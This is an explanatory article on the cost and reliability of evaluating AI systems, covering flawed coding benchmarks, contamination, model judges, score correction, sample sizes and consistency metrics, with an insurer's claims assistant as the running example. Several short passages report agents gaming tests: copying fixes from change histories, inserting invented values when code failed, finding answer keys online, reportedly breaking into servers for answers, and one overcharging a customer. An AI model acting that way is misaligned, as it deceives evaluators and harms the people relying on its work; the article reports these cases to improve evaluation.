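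SWE-bench Verified soon became a standard result for companies to report when they released a model. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were the models' fault, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that 59.4% of those problems had serious faults in the tests or the description, despite the earlier screening.

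In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. For one problem, the solution had to include a function named "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description didn't include. For example, a developer had fixed three issues at once, and the description covered only one of them. Another 5.1% had other faults.

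The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. If all the problems outside the audit were sound, a model that solved every fair problem and no unfair one would score about 84%. The best models had almost reached that score, so better programming could raise it only a little further.

Scores could also rise because models had memorised the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning mentioned release notes describing the change the tests required. OpenAI then used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorised. For some tasks, each could reproduce the developers' fix or details of the description word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. This kind of memorisation, called contamination, is especially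 damaging on a benchmark with unfair tests, because a model that has memorised the original fix can pass tests that a capable programmer would fail.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI's recommended replacement, a set of longer tasks called SWE-Bench Pro, didn't last either. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after an audit of the 731 public tasks. Software flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents then inspected the code and ran the tests, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 and found 249 broken.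 OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public set is broken.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, gives a lower figure, with 15 to 24% of tasks unsolvable. The two results may be closer than they look, because OpenAI also counted tests that were too lenient, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the public set. Without those, OpenAI's total falls from 34.1% to about 25%. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories (The Decoder, *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*).

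The second audit suggests that checking is getting cheaper, since the agents found most of what the engineers found. The insurer could use a model the same way, starting with questions that every version of its assistant fails. But it should also check a random sample of the questions that the assistant passes, because repairing only the failures would leave the lenient graders in place and the score would gradually rise.

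### Replacing questions that still work

Even a question with no faults can become too easy to be useful. Humanity's Last Exam was created with harder questions because leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, once a demanding academic test. When scores are that high, good systems are hard to tell apart, and most of the remaining failures may come from bad questions. If the claims assistant improves from 80% to 98%, for example, it will fail only eight of its 400 questions. The insurer can keep those 400 to catch regressions, but to compare new versions it needs more questions from the parts of its traffic where the assistant still makes mistakes.

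In a product's test set, the reference answers are likely to become outdated before the questions become too easy. A change in policy wording can make dozens of answers wrong at once. The customers' messages may still be realistic, so the team may only need to revise the answers. This takes less time than writing new questions if the team has recorded which policy clause each answer depends on.

The usual protection against contamination is to keep questions private. OpenAI has published only 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks. Phan and colleagues also hold back a private set, and later built a second by reviewing thousands of late submissions by hand. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version with regular corrections and new questions. OpenAI says that having experts write tests privately is "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". But of 17 agent benchmarks in a review that Hugging Face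 cites, seven had no held-out questions and another five had unsuitable ones.

Keeping a test set private requires extra questions, and the owner also has to pay for all the checking, as the insurer must anyway. Outsiders found errors in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read it.

Replacing questions also makes scores harder to compare from year to year. If the assistant scored 80% last year and 83% on this year's questions, the new questions may be easier. The team can run the same version of the assistant on both sets to see how much of the change comes from the questions. If it replaces only part of the set each year, it can also compare results on the questions that stayed the same.

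### The bill for the claims assistant

The $60,000 assumes that the insurer can use every draft. Suppose it has to discard a quarter of them, which is optimistic by the standards of SWE-bench but reasonable for questions that specialists write for the purpose. It then needs 400 / 0.75, or about 533, drafts to end up with 400 questions:

**cost per usable question = cost per draft / share of drafts kept = $150 / 0.75 = $200**

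Someone also has to check the drafts to find the quarter that are faulty. The table assumes that a second specialist spends half an hour on each draft, which costs $37.50 per draft, and that the insurer replaces a fifth of the set, or 80 questions, every year after the first. All figures are illustrative.

| | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the questions, if every draft is usable | $60,000 | $12,000 |
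| Extra drafts to make up for the discarded quarter | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Checking all the drafts | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| **Total** | **$100,000** | **$20,000** |

Over three years, the set costs $140,000, more than twice the original $60,000. Discarding a smaller share of drafts is probably the easiest way to reduce that cost. The insurer could commission 40 questions, check them, and find out why the bad ones failed before ordering the rest. If clearer instructions cut discards from a quarter of drafts to a tenth, the insurer would need about 444 drafts instead of 533 and would save nearly $17,000 in the first year.

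## How are the answers graded, and what does grading cost?

One evaluation of the claims assistant, with 400 questions and five attempts at each, produces 2,000 replies that the harness must grade. A program can check a reply for almost nothing, but only if correct replies have a specific feature it can detect. A model judge can assess free text, and would cost $200 at an illustrative price of $0.10 a reply. Claims specialists would cost $10,000 at $5 for the four minutes they spend on each reply, which is ten times the $1,000 it costs to run the assistant on the whole test.

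That price difference is a strong reason to use a model judge. But the judge's mistakes can change the score more than most improvements to the assistant would, so the insurer also has to pay to measure how often the judge is wrong.

### Code, model judges and people

| | Code | Model judge | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can judge | Definite results, such as a number or a database entry | Free text, such as an explanation of what a policy covers | Anything within the person's expertise |
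| Typical errors | Rejects unusual correct answers, accepts wrong ones that satisfy the rule | Too strict or too lenient in a consistent direction | Disagrees with other experts |
| Set-up | A short program for each check | 100 or more human labels, then regular upkeep | A written standard and some practice cases |
| Cost per reply | Close to zero | Usually cents, sometimes dollars | $5 for the insurer, hundreds of dollars for long agent runs |

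Anthropic advises developers to choose the fastest, most reliable and most scalable grading method that suits the task, and ranks code-based grading first. The insurer can use code to check whether the assistant opened the right policy and whether the documents it asked for match the list in the reference answer, but not whether a worried customer would understand the explanation.

The insurer needs a person or a model judge for that. The judge receives the customer's message, the reply and grading instructions, often with a reference answer or a rubric (a list of separate criteria). hamel.dev's *Should I build automated evaluators for every failure mode I find?* (2025), a page from Husain and Shankar's guide, warns that a model judge needs at least 100 labelled examples, weekly maintenance, and coordination between developers, product managers and subject experts. At $5 each, 100 labels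 cost $500, so the upkeep is probably the larger expense. The page recommends building judges only for problems that persist after the team has fixed its instructions to the assistant. For example, if replies are too long because nobody told the assistant to be brief, the insurer should add that instruction rather than build a judge.

A model can also write the rubric. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent explored the code behind each programming task and wrote criteria for a good solution, at a median cost of $1.16 per task. Caching, which lets providers charge less for text they have recently processed, cut this to about $0.25. The team pays for each rubric once, and grading a solution takes a single call to the judge.

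Husain and Shankar prefer pass or fail to a rating from 1 to 5, whoever does the grading. People disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and they tend to choose the middle of the scale to avoid a hard decision. To record partial success, a team can split the question into several pass-or-fail checks, such as one for each of five facts the reply should contain.

Experts can differ widely even when the task is clear. The reviewers in *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, graded the same answers without seeing each other's grades. On average, the highest and lowest grades for an answer were 23.9 raw points apart, in line with earlier findings about German legal examinations. The insurer should therefore have two specialists grade some of the same replies before it treats either one's grades as correct.

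### When grading costs more than running

Grading can cost more than running the system, depending on the judge. PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark, asks agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers and grades them on 8,316 criteria, or about 416 per paper. Hugging Face puts the cost of one attempt at $400 per paper with OpenAI's o1 model. Grading it cost $66 with the smaller o3-mini as the judge, which added a sixth to the bill, but would have cost about $830 with o1, which would have tripled the bill. These prices are for models from late 2024 and early 2025, so the dollar amounts are out of date, but the relative costs are still useful.

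More recent figures show the same spread. Wang and colleagues paid $249.60 in model fees for their best judge to grade 305 agent runs on desktop tasks, or $0.82 per run. The 14 agents they tested cost between $0.15 and $9.56 per task, so the judge cost more than the agent for five of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.51. The cheapest judge cost about $0.03 per run but was less accurate.

The cost of grading also depends on how often the judge rereads the same material. In *MyPCBench* (2026), another test of agents that operate a computer, the judge rereads the whole run, including up to 100 screenshots, for every criterion. Wang and colleagues began with an even more expensive design, which asked the judge about every subgoal at every step. With an average of 55 steps and nine subgoals, that would be around 500 questions per run. They eventually fitted everything into one request, but only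 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could accept a request that large.

Short written answers are cheaper to grade. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending $130.06 to have two judges grade three research systems on 65 questions. The judges made 5,586 judgments, each on a single criterion, at an average of 2.3 cents per criterion and 33 cents each time a judge graded an answer. At that rate, the insurer's $0.10 would pay for about four criteria. The cheaper judge, Gemini 3 Flash, cost about a sixth as much as the other and ranked the systems in the same order, but it gave higher scores. Nobody checked which judge was right, so the cheaper one may be adequate for choosing between systems but not for measuring how good they are.

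### How often model judges are wrong

On many tasks, a good model judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software specification, two reviewers agreed on 89.6% of 852 criteria, and a single model judgment matched a reviewer's 89.9% of the time.

Such comparisons can make the judge look better than it is, depending on how researchers handle disagreement among human labelers. Many researchers pool several people's labels into one and measure the judge against that label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that when the people disagree, this method often makes a judge appear to match or beat them. *SLR-Eval* avoids the problem by comparing the judge with each reviewer separately.

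A judge's accuracy can also vary within one task. The best judge that Wang and colleagues tested was nearly as good as a human reviewer at recognising whether an agent had completed a subgoal, but much worse at recognising that a subgoal was impossible. It judged the subgoal impossible in 5.1% of the labelled steps, whereas people did so in 15.3%. A similar weakness would matter to the insurer, whose assistant sometimes has to tell customers that their policy doesn't allow what they want.

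In *BenGER*, the judge GPT-5.4 mini passed a statistical test of whether it could replace a human grader on law answers written by people, scoring 0.60 against a pass mark of 0.5. It scored zero on answers written by language models. The comparison used only one expert's grades, but it suggests that a judge validated on replies from the insurer's staff may not be reliable for grading the assistant's replies.

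*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises two well-known biases. Judges that compare two answers are influenced by their order, and judges tend to favour text from their own model. The insurer can avoid the first bias by grading one reply at a time. Recent evidence on the second is mixed. In *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 led two rivals by 2.6 points when a Claude model acted as judge and simulated user. It led by the same margin with GPT-5.4 in those roles, and by 5.3 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Favouritism doesn't explain that result, although it could still affect other tasks.

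A judge that is consistently too lenient or too strict is harder to guard against, because the direction of the error differs between models. In *UDHRBench* (2026), where judges looked for human-rights violations in chatbot answers, one model missed 14 violations for every compliant answer it wrongly flagged, while another flagged too many answers.

Adding judges helped only slightly in *SLR-Eval*, where the majority of nine model judgments agreed with the reviewers only about one percentage point more often than a single judgment did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that this is because models often make the same mistakes, and a vote can't correct an error that most of the jurors share. On 92 health-related verdicts that one judge got wrong, three language models repeated the error 55.8% of the time, about twice the rate expected if their mistakes were independent.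 Across the datasets, a jury of those three models never beat the best single judge, though choosing that judge with hindsight favoured it.

### Correcting the judge's score

If a team knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the score. Suppose the judge passes 85% of the assistant's replies, and the insurer has its specialists grade a random 200 of them. These figures are illustrative:

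| | Specialists pass | Specialists fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 152 | 18 |
| **Judge fails** | 3 | 27 |

The judge agrees with the specialists on 179 of the 200 replies, or 89.5%, about the same as in *SLR-Eval*. But 18 of its 21 mistakes are bad replies that it passes. It passes 152 of the 155 good replies (a sensitivity of 0.98) but fails only 27 of the 45 bad ones (a specificity of 0.60).

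The judge's reported pass rate combines the good replies that it passes with the bad ones that it lets through:

**reported = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)**

Solving for the true pass rate gives the correction formula:

**true pass rate = (reported + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

For the insurer, this is (0.85 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.58, or about 77.6%, so the judge's score of 85% was more than seven points too high. The formula comes from medicine, where researchers have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

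The denominator, 0.58, is also the factor by which the judge shrinks differences between versions. If the insurer's new version really improves by ten points, the reported score rises by only 5.8. Grading more questions reduces chance error but not the judge's bias, so a lenient judge would still report about 85% after grading 20,000 replies. This limits Anthropic's advice to prefer many automatically graded questions over a few hand-graded ones.

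A model judge can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on questions about statutes, a model judge passed 62.1% of GPT-4o's answers, while people passed 72.0%. The two agreed on 88.3% of the answers, so the agreement rate alone would not reveal the roughly ten-point error in the score. Most of the disagreements were answers that people accepted and the judge rejected, sometimes because a correct answer lacked detail.

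The accuracy of the correction depends on the labels, and the insurer estimated specificity from only 45 bad replies. If the true specificity were 0.50, the corrected pass rate would be 72.9%, and if it were 0.70, it would be 80.9%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first and then choosing how many good and bad replies to include. By their formula, the insurer would do better with about 88 bad replies and 112 good ones. But finding enough bad replies is hard, because the insurer doesn't know which replies are bad until they are labelled.

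### Combining human and machine labels

If specialists have to label 200 replies anyway, the insurer could ignore the judge and report the pass rate from those labels, 155/200 or 77.5%. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. None of the seven judges they tested there was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than the same number of human labels used directly, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Their formula implies that a judge equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must be correct about 85% of the time before the correction can help at all, and about 89% of the time when the true pass rate is 80%.

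Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the judge's pass rate on the replies without human labels, then subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones:

**estimate = judge's rate on unlabelled replies − (judge's rate − human rate on labelled replies)**

The insurer's judge passes 85% of the unlabelled replies. On the labelled sample it also passes 85%, while the specialists pass 77.5%, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. Subtracting that difference from the judge's 85% on the unlabelled replies gives an estimated pass rate of 77.5%.

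All three methods give almost the same estimate here, but they differ in precision. With 200 labels, the specialists' pass rate alone would be within about 5.8 points of the true rate in 95% of samples. The margin is 6.3 points for the correction formula and 4.4 for prediction-powered inference. These margins count only the chance error from labelling 200 replies, and the choice of questions adds more. The insurer would need about 350 labels to reach 4.4 points with human labels alone. The $200 judge therefore saves $750 of specialists' time, even though it passes two in five bad replies.

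Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction formula in large samples. They also describe a refinement, PPI++, which multiplies the judge's contribution by a number λ. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The method picks the λ that minimizes chance error, so a useless judge does little harm.

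Reusing old labels for a new version would save money, but each method then relies on an assumption that may be false. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error stays the same, while the correction formula assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity do. Suppose a new version's true pass rate is 90%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. The judge would pass 92.2% of answers, and subtracting the old error of 7.5 points would give 84.7%. The correction formula would give 90%, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it when the share of good answers changes.

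The correction formula assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every version. Fiedler (2026) tested this assumption in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using two small models' answers to exam questions. He measured the judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. In biology, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. When Fiedler corrected both models' biology scores with labels for only one model's answers, one comparison confidently ranked the worse model higher. Fresh labels for each version are therefore safer when a decision depends on the comparison, and prediction-powered inference makes better use of them.

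### Why the final answer is not enough

A grader that checks only the outcome can pass an agent that did no work. τ-bench, the airline and retail benchmark that HAL also uses, mainly checks whether the database ends in the correct state. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the booking and refuse. An agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same state as one that handles the request correctly. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. It passes the same tasks every time, so repeating the test would not expose the flaw in the grading.

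An agent can also get a correct result in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. Kapoor and colleagues had GPT-5 search 2,184 of HAL's logs for behaviours such as cheating and breaking instructions. On a benchmark of web research tasks, they found eight cases where an agent came across the benchmark's own answers online. In two of the three cases they describe in detail, the agent did not use the answer. Other agents did cheat, including one that could not get a research paper's code to run and edited the file to insert invented values.

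Protecting answer keys matters more as agents become more capable. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 security incident at OpenAI as evidence that strong agents can break into outside servers to get the answers.

Graders can also use logs to tell apart failures that receive the same score. A web agent that fails a task gets zero whether it gave up or leaked the user's credit card number while trying. In the airline logs, one agent charged a customer $2,010 despite a $1,000 budget and used the wrong payment method. Those runs came from the scaffold with the leaked test questions, but the logs still showed mistakes that would cost a real airline money.

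A model that reads logs needs checking like any other judge. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed 116 flagged logs by hand and confirmed between 87% and 100% of the flags, depending on the benchmark. They didn't measure how many problems the model missed, because people would have had to read long logs that the model hadn't flagged.

Code can do part of this work more reliably. Ye and colleagues record what the agent did, what the connected services received and what the workspace looked like afterwards. Code checks definite facts in these records, such as whether the agent took a forbidden action, and a model judge handles matters such as the quality of the writing. A plain model judge missed 44% of the safety violations that the combined system detected, and 13% of the failures to recover from errors. In their scoring formula, safety multiplies everything else:

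**score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness)**

The weights α and β add up to 1, and robustness measures recovery from errors such as a service timing out. A forbidden action sets safety to zero, so an agent can't make up for it by completing the rest of the task well.

### A grading plan for the claims assistant

The insurer can divide the work in a similar way. For every reply, code checks the log to confirm that the assistant opened the right customer's policy and did not approve a claim on its own. A reply that says "yes, you're covered" fails if the assistant never looked at the policy, even if the customer is covered. The model judge then grades the explanation, and specialists label a random sample of 200 replies for prediction-powered inference. All figures are illustrative.

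| Grader | Replies | Cost per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 2,000 | Close to zero |
| Model judge | 2,000 | $200 |
| Specialists | 200 | $1,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,200** |

This is 12% of the cost of having specialists grade everything, but still more than the $1,000 the insurer pays to run the assistant. Human labels for a tenth of the replies raise the average cost of grading from $0.10 to $0.60 per attempt. The insurer can skip the human labels when it only wants an early indication of whether a small change has helped, and pay for a fresh sample when it changes the assistant's model, changes the judge or decides whether to release a new version.

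## How many questions and repeats does a dependable score need?

The claims assistant scored 80% on 400 questions the insurer picked at random. A different 400 would have given a slightly different score, and so would a second run on the same questions, because the assistant's answers vary. More questions and repeated runs both reduce these chance errors. Extra questions help most when the insurer wants to know how good the assistant is, while repeats help most in checking whether a new version is worse.

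To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat the 400 questions as a single random sample of the insurer's traffic, without groups or weights, and assume the grading is correct. The insurer's figures are still illustrative.

### The chance error in one score

Each question has its own pass rate, which the insurer would find if it could ask the question thousands of times. Suppose the assistant always passes 272 of the 400 questions, always fails 32, and passes each of the other 96 half the time. Its average pass rate is then (272 + 48) / 400 = 80%.

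Luck can affect the score through the choice of questions, since the sample may contain too many easy ones. The variance between questions, B, measures how much their pass rates differ. It is the average squared distance from the mean:

**B = 0.68 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.24 × (0.5 − 0.8)² + 0.08 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.10**

Luck can also affect the answers, since the assistant may happen to pass 55 of the 96 uncertain questions instead of 48. A single attempt at a question with pass rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when the assistant always passes or always fails. The variance within questions, W, is the average of p(1 − p) over all the questions, which here is 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06.

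With n questions and k attempts at each, the two combine as follows:

**variance of the score = (B + W/k) / n**

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error. In about 95% of samples, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true pass rate. With one attempt per question, the insurer's standard error is √(0.16 / 400) = 0.02, or 2.0 percentage points, so the true pass rate is probably between 76% and 84%.

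| Questions | Attempts at each | Standard error | Running and automatic grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.0 points | $240 |
| 400 | 5 | 1.7 points | $1,200 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.9 points | $1,200 |

Asking each question five times costs five times as much as asking it once and barely reduces the score's error. Repeats shrink only W, so even an unlimited number would leave an error of 1.6 points from the choice of questions. Spending the same $1,200 on 2,000 different questions would more than halve the error.

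But writing 1,600 more questions would cost $400,000, at the $250 the insurer spent on each usable, checked question in its first year. Adding only 171 makes more sense. With 571 questions and one attempt at each, the standard error would be 1.7 points, the same as with 400 questions and five attempts at each. The extra questions would cost about $43,000, but each evaluation would cost $343 instead of $1,200, so the insurer would recover the money after about 50 evaluations, or half a year.

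Repeats help more when W is large relative to B. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case where the questions' pass rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. W is then twice B, so two attempts per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but further attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds. W tends to be large for agents. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents repeatedly on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the scores had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points even at temperature zero. That implies a W of at least 0.11, nearly twice the insurer's.

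A team can easily understate the error in its score. If the insurer treated its five attempts at 400 questions as 2,000 independent answers, it would calculate a standard error of 0.9 points when the real one is 1.7. It would also understate the error if it ran the whole test several times and reported only how much the scores varied, which would be about 1.2 points for a single run. That spread reflects only W, because every run uses the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, warns that some benchmark studies use this spread as their only measure of error.

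Lowering the temperature to make answers less random isn't a good solution either. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions and its pass rates are again spread evenly. At temperature zero, it always gets a question right if its pass rate was above 50%, and always gets it wrong otherwise. W falls to zero, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is no more precise than before, and repeating it no longer helps. The team would also be testing the model at a setting customers may never use.

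### Comparing two versions

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether a new version of the assistant is worse than the current one. If it tests them on separate samples of 400 questions each, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √2 × 2.0 = 2.8 points, because both scores contain chance error. The insurer can reduce this error with a paired comparison, which means giving both versions the same questions and subtracting their results question by question. An unusually hard question lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels out.

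If the change affects all questions equally, B disappears from the formula:

**variance of the difference = 2W / (k·n)**

With one attempt per question, the standard error is √(0.12 / 400), or 1.7 points. Five attempts per question reduce it to 0.8 points. The same repeats barely reduced the error in the overall score, but they help much more here because the only chance error left comes from variation between attempts at the same question.

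The assumption can't be exactly right, since a question that the assistant already passes every time has no room to improve. Real changes also help with some requests and harm others. To allow for this, let D be the variance in the size of the effect from one question to the next:

**variance of the difference = (D + 2W/k) / n**

Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured these errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. As a rule of thumb, with one attempt per question, the standard error of a paired difference was about the same as that of a single model's score. For the insurer that would be 2.0 points, which implies a D of 0.04. Two versions of one assistant are probably more alike than two different models, so the insurer's real error should lie between 2.0 points and the figure for a uniform change.

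The team also needs to decide how likely the test should be to detect a real difference. A common standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. That requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors.

| Questions for the two versions | Attempts at each | Standard error of the difference | Smallest change the test detects 80% of the time |
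|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 1 | 2.8 points | 7.9 points |
| Different | 5 | 2.4 points | 6.6 points |
| Same | 1 | 1.7 to 2.0 points | 4.9 to 5.6 points |
| Same | 5 | 0.8 to 1.3 points | 2.2 to 3.5 points |

So if the insurer ran each version only once, it would often miss a four-point regression. Bjarnason and colleagues similarly conclude that a gain of two or three points in published research may be just noise.

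Wang's results suggest that repeats are useful well beyond this example. In most of the paired comparisons, randomness in the answers caused more error than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions, a typical comparison of two models on separate samples needs a difference of about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing the questions lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same model. The difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per question, which could easily be chance, and 3.5 after averaging the results of five successive checkpoints.

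Rearranging the formula gives the number of questions needed to detect a difference of δ:

**n = 2.8² × (D + 2W/k) / δ²**

To detect a three-point change, the insurer needs about 210 to 560 questions with five attempts at each, or about 1,050 to 1,400 with one attempt. Its 400 questions and five attempts are therefore reasonable. To detect a one-point change, it would need nine times as many questions, or about 1,900 to 5,000 with five attempts at each.

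Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation that detecting a three-point difference takes 969. The calculation assumes a D of 1/9, nearly three times the insurer's larger value, and no randomness in the answers. It is better suited to a public benchmark that has to distinguish between unrelated models than to a company comparing versions of one product. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

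### When questions are related

These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but test writers often make several from the same material. If four questions cover the same policy, an assistant that misreads the policy may fail all four. Those four results contain less information than results from questions about four different policies.

The loss depends on the number of questions from each source, m, and on how similar their results are. Statisticians measure the similarity by a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Related questions multiply the variance by:

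**1 + (m − 1)ρ**

If the insurer wrote four questions about each of 100 claim files and ρ was 0.3, the variance would be 1.9 times as large. The standard error with one attempt would rise from 2.0 to 2.8 points, and the 400 questions would give the same precision as about 210 independent ones.

The effect can be much larger. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was three times as large once the calculation allowed for shared passages. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied school mathematics problems that come in many variants of the same template. A 100-problem test had a standard error of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when it used ten variants of each of ten templates. The correlation between variants of the same template was about 0.74, so by the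 formula the 100 problems were worth only about 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% error bars contained the true score only about half the time.

A shared source matters less when the questions differ more from each other. On SWE-bench Verified, where many tasks come from the same software project, Qiu found a correlation of only about 0.04 between results on such tasks. But 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 picked at random from the whole set.

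A team can correct for related questions after the test, but the usual corrections fail when the questions come from very few sources. If they all come from one policy, the results don't show how the assistant handles other policies. Qiu recommends estimating the correlation from earlier results. On SWE-bench Verified, data from ten earlier systems predicted the increase in error for a typical new system to within 3%, except when all 40 tasks came from one project. The insurer could do the same with its last few evaluations before paying for new questions, then spread those questions over as many policies and claim files as possible.

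### Small samples

The overall score can be dependable while the scores for particular groups are not. The insurer tested the assistant once on each of 100 complaints, and it passed 60. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 4.9 points, so the true pass rate for complaints could easily be from 50% to 70%. A proportional sample would have included 20 complaints, and the standard error would have been 11 points. The insurer would need about 370 complaints to get within five points of the true rate.

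The usual formula for error bars is also unreliable for very small groups of questions. If the assistant passed 18 of 20 questions, the 95% range would run from 77% to 103%. If it passed all 20, the standard error would be zero, which would wrongly imply that the insurer could be certain the assistant never fails.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to Miller's approach because the usual formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which describes averages in large samples. Specialised tests are often small because good questions are expensive. One set of 510 labelled contracts they mention cost an estimated $2 million. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations in which they knew the true pass rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% error bars contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

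They recommend two alternatives, which need only a few lines of code. The Wilson interval is an adjusted formula from 1927 that always stays between 0% and 100%. A Bayesian interval starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely, then updates on the results. For an assistant that passes 20 out of 20, both put the lower limit at about 84%.

The shortfall at 100 questions is too small to change many decisions. The objection matters more for groups of 20 or 30 questions and for pass rates near 100%, where a good product should score. Since the better methods cost nothing extra, the insurer might as well use the Wilson interval for every group.

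### Succeeding every time

An 80% pass rate could mean that an agent passes every question four times out of five, or that it always passes 80% of the questions and never passes the rest. The difference matters if someone relies on the agent to do the same job every day. The pass^k metric measures this consistency as the probability that an agent passes the same question in all k attempts, averaged over the questions.

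Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced the measure. They estimate it by making m attempts at each question, counting the successes, c, and working out what share of the possible groups of k attempts contain only successes:

**pass^k = average of C(c, k) / C(m, k)**

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. If the assistant passes a question in four of five attempts, six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, so pass^2 for that question is 60%. The formula requires at least k attempts at each question.

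On τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on one attempt, but its pass^8, the rate at which it succeeded on all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, independently each time, its pass^8 would have been under 2%. The much higher actual figure means that its failures were concentrated in certain tasks, while it handled others dependably.

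The claims assistant shows the same pattern more strongly. It always passes 68% of its questions and has a 1 in 256 chance of passing each uncertain one eight times in a row, so its pass^8 is about 68%. An assistant with an 80% chance on every question would have a pass^8 of 17%. Both would serve customers who ask only once equally well. But the insurer could more easily improve the assistant with the higher pass^8, because it could study the 32 questions that always fail and send similar requests to its staff in the meantime.

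Newer agents still solve far fewer tasks on every attempt than on at least one. Ye and colleagues gave 14 models three attempts at each of 199 text-based tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 82.9% of the tasks at least once, but Claude solved 67.8% all three times and Gemini only 57.8%. The researchers then made calls to outside services fail or run slowly at random. Even when this affected 60% of calls, the share of tasks solved at least once hardly changed, but the share solved all three times fell by up to 24 percentage points.

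Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied why agents that operate a desktop computer are inconsistent. One agent, using GPT-5, solved about 78% of its tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% all ten times. When the researchers removed the randomness in how models pick their words, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose for two small open models, from 13% to 18% and from 15% to 21%, but fell for another from 22% to 17%.

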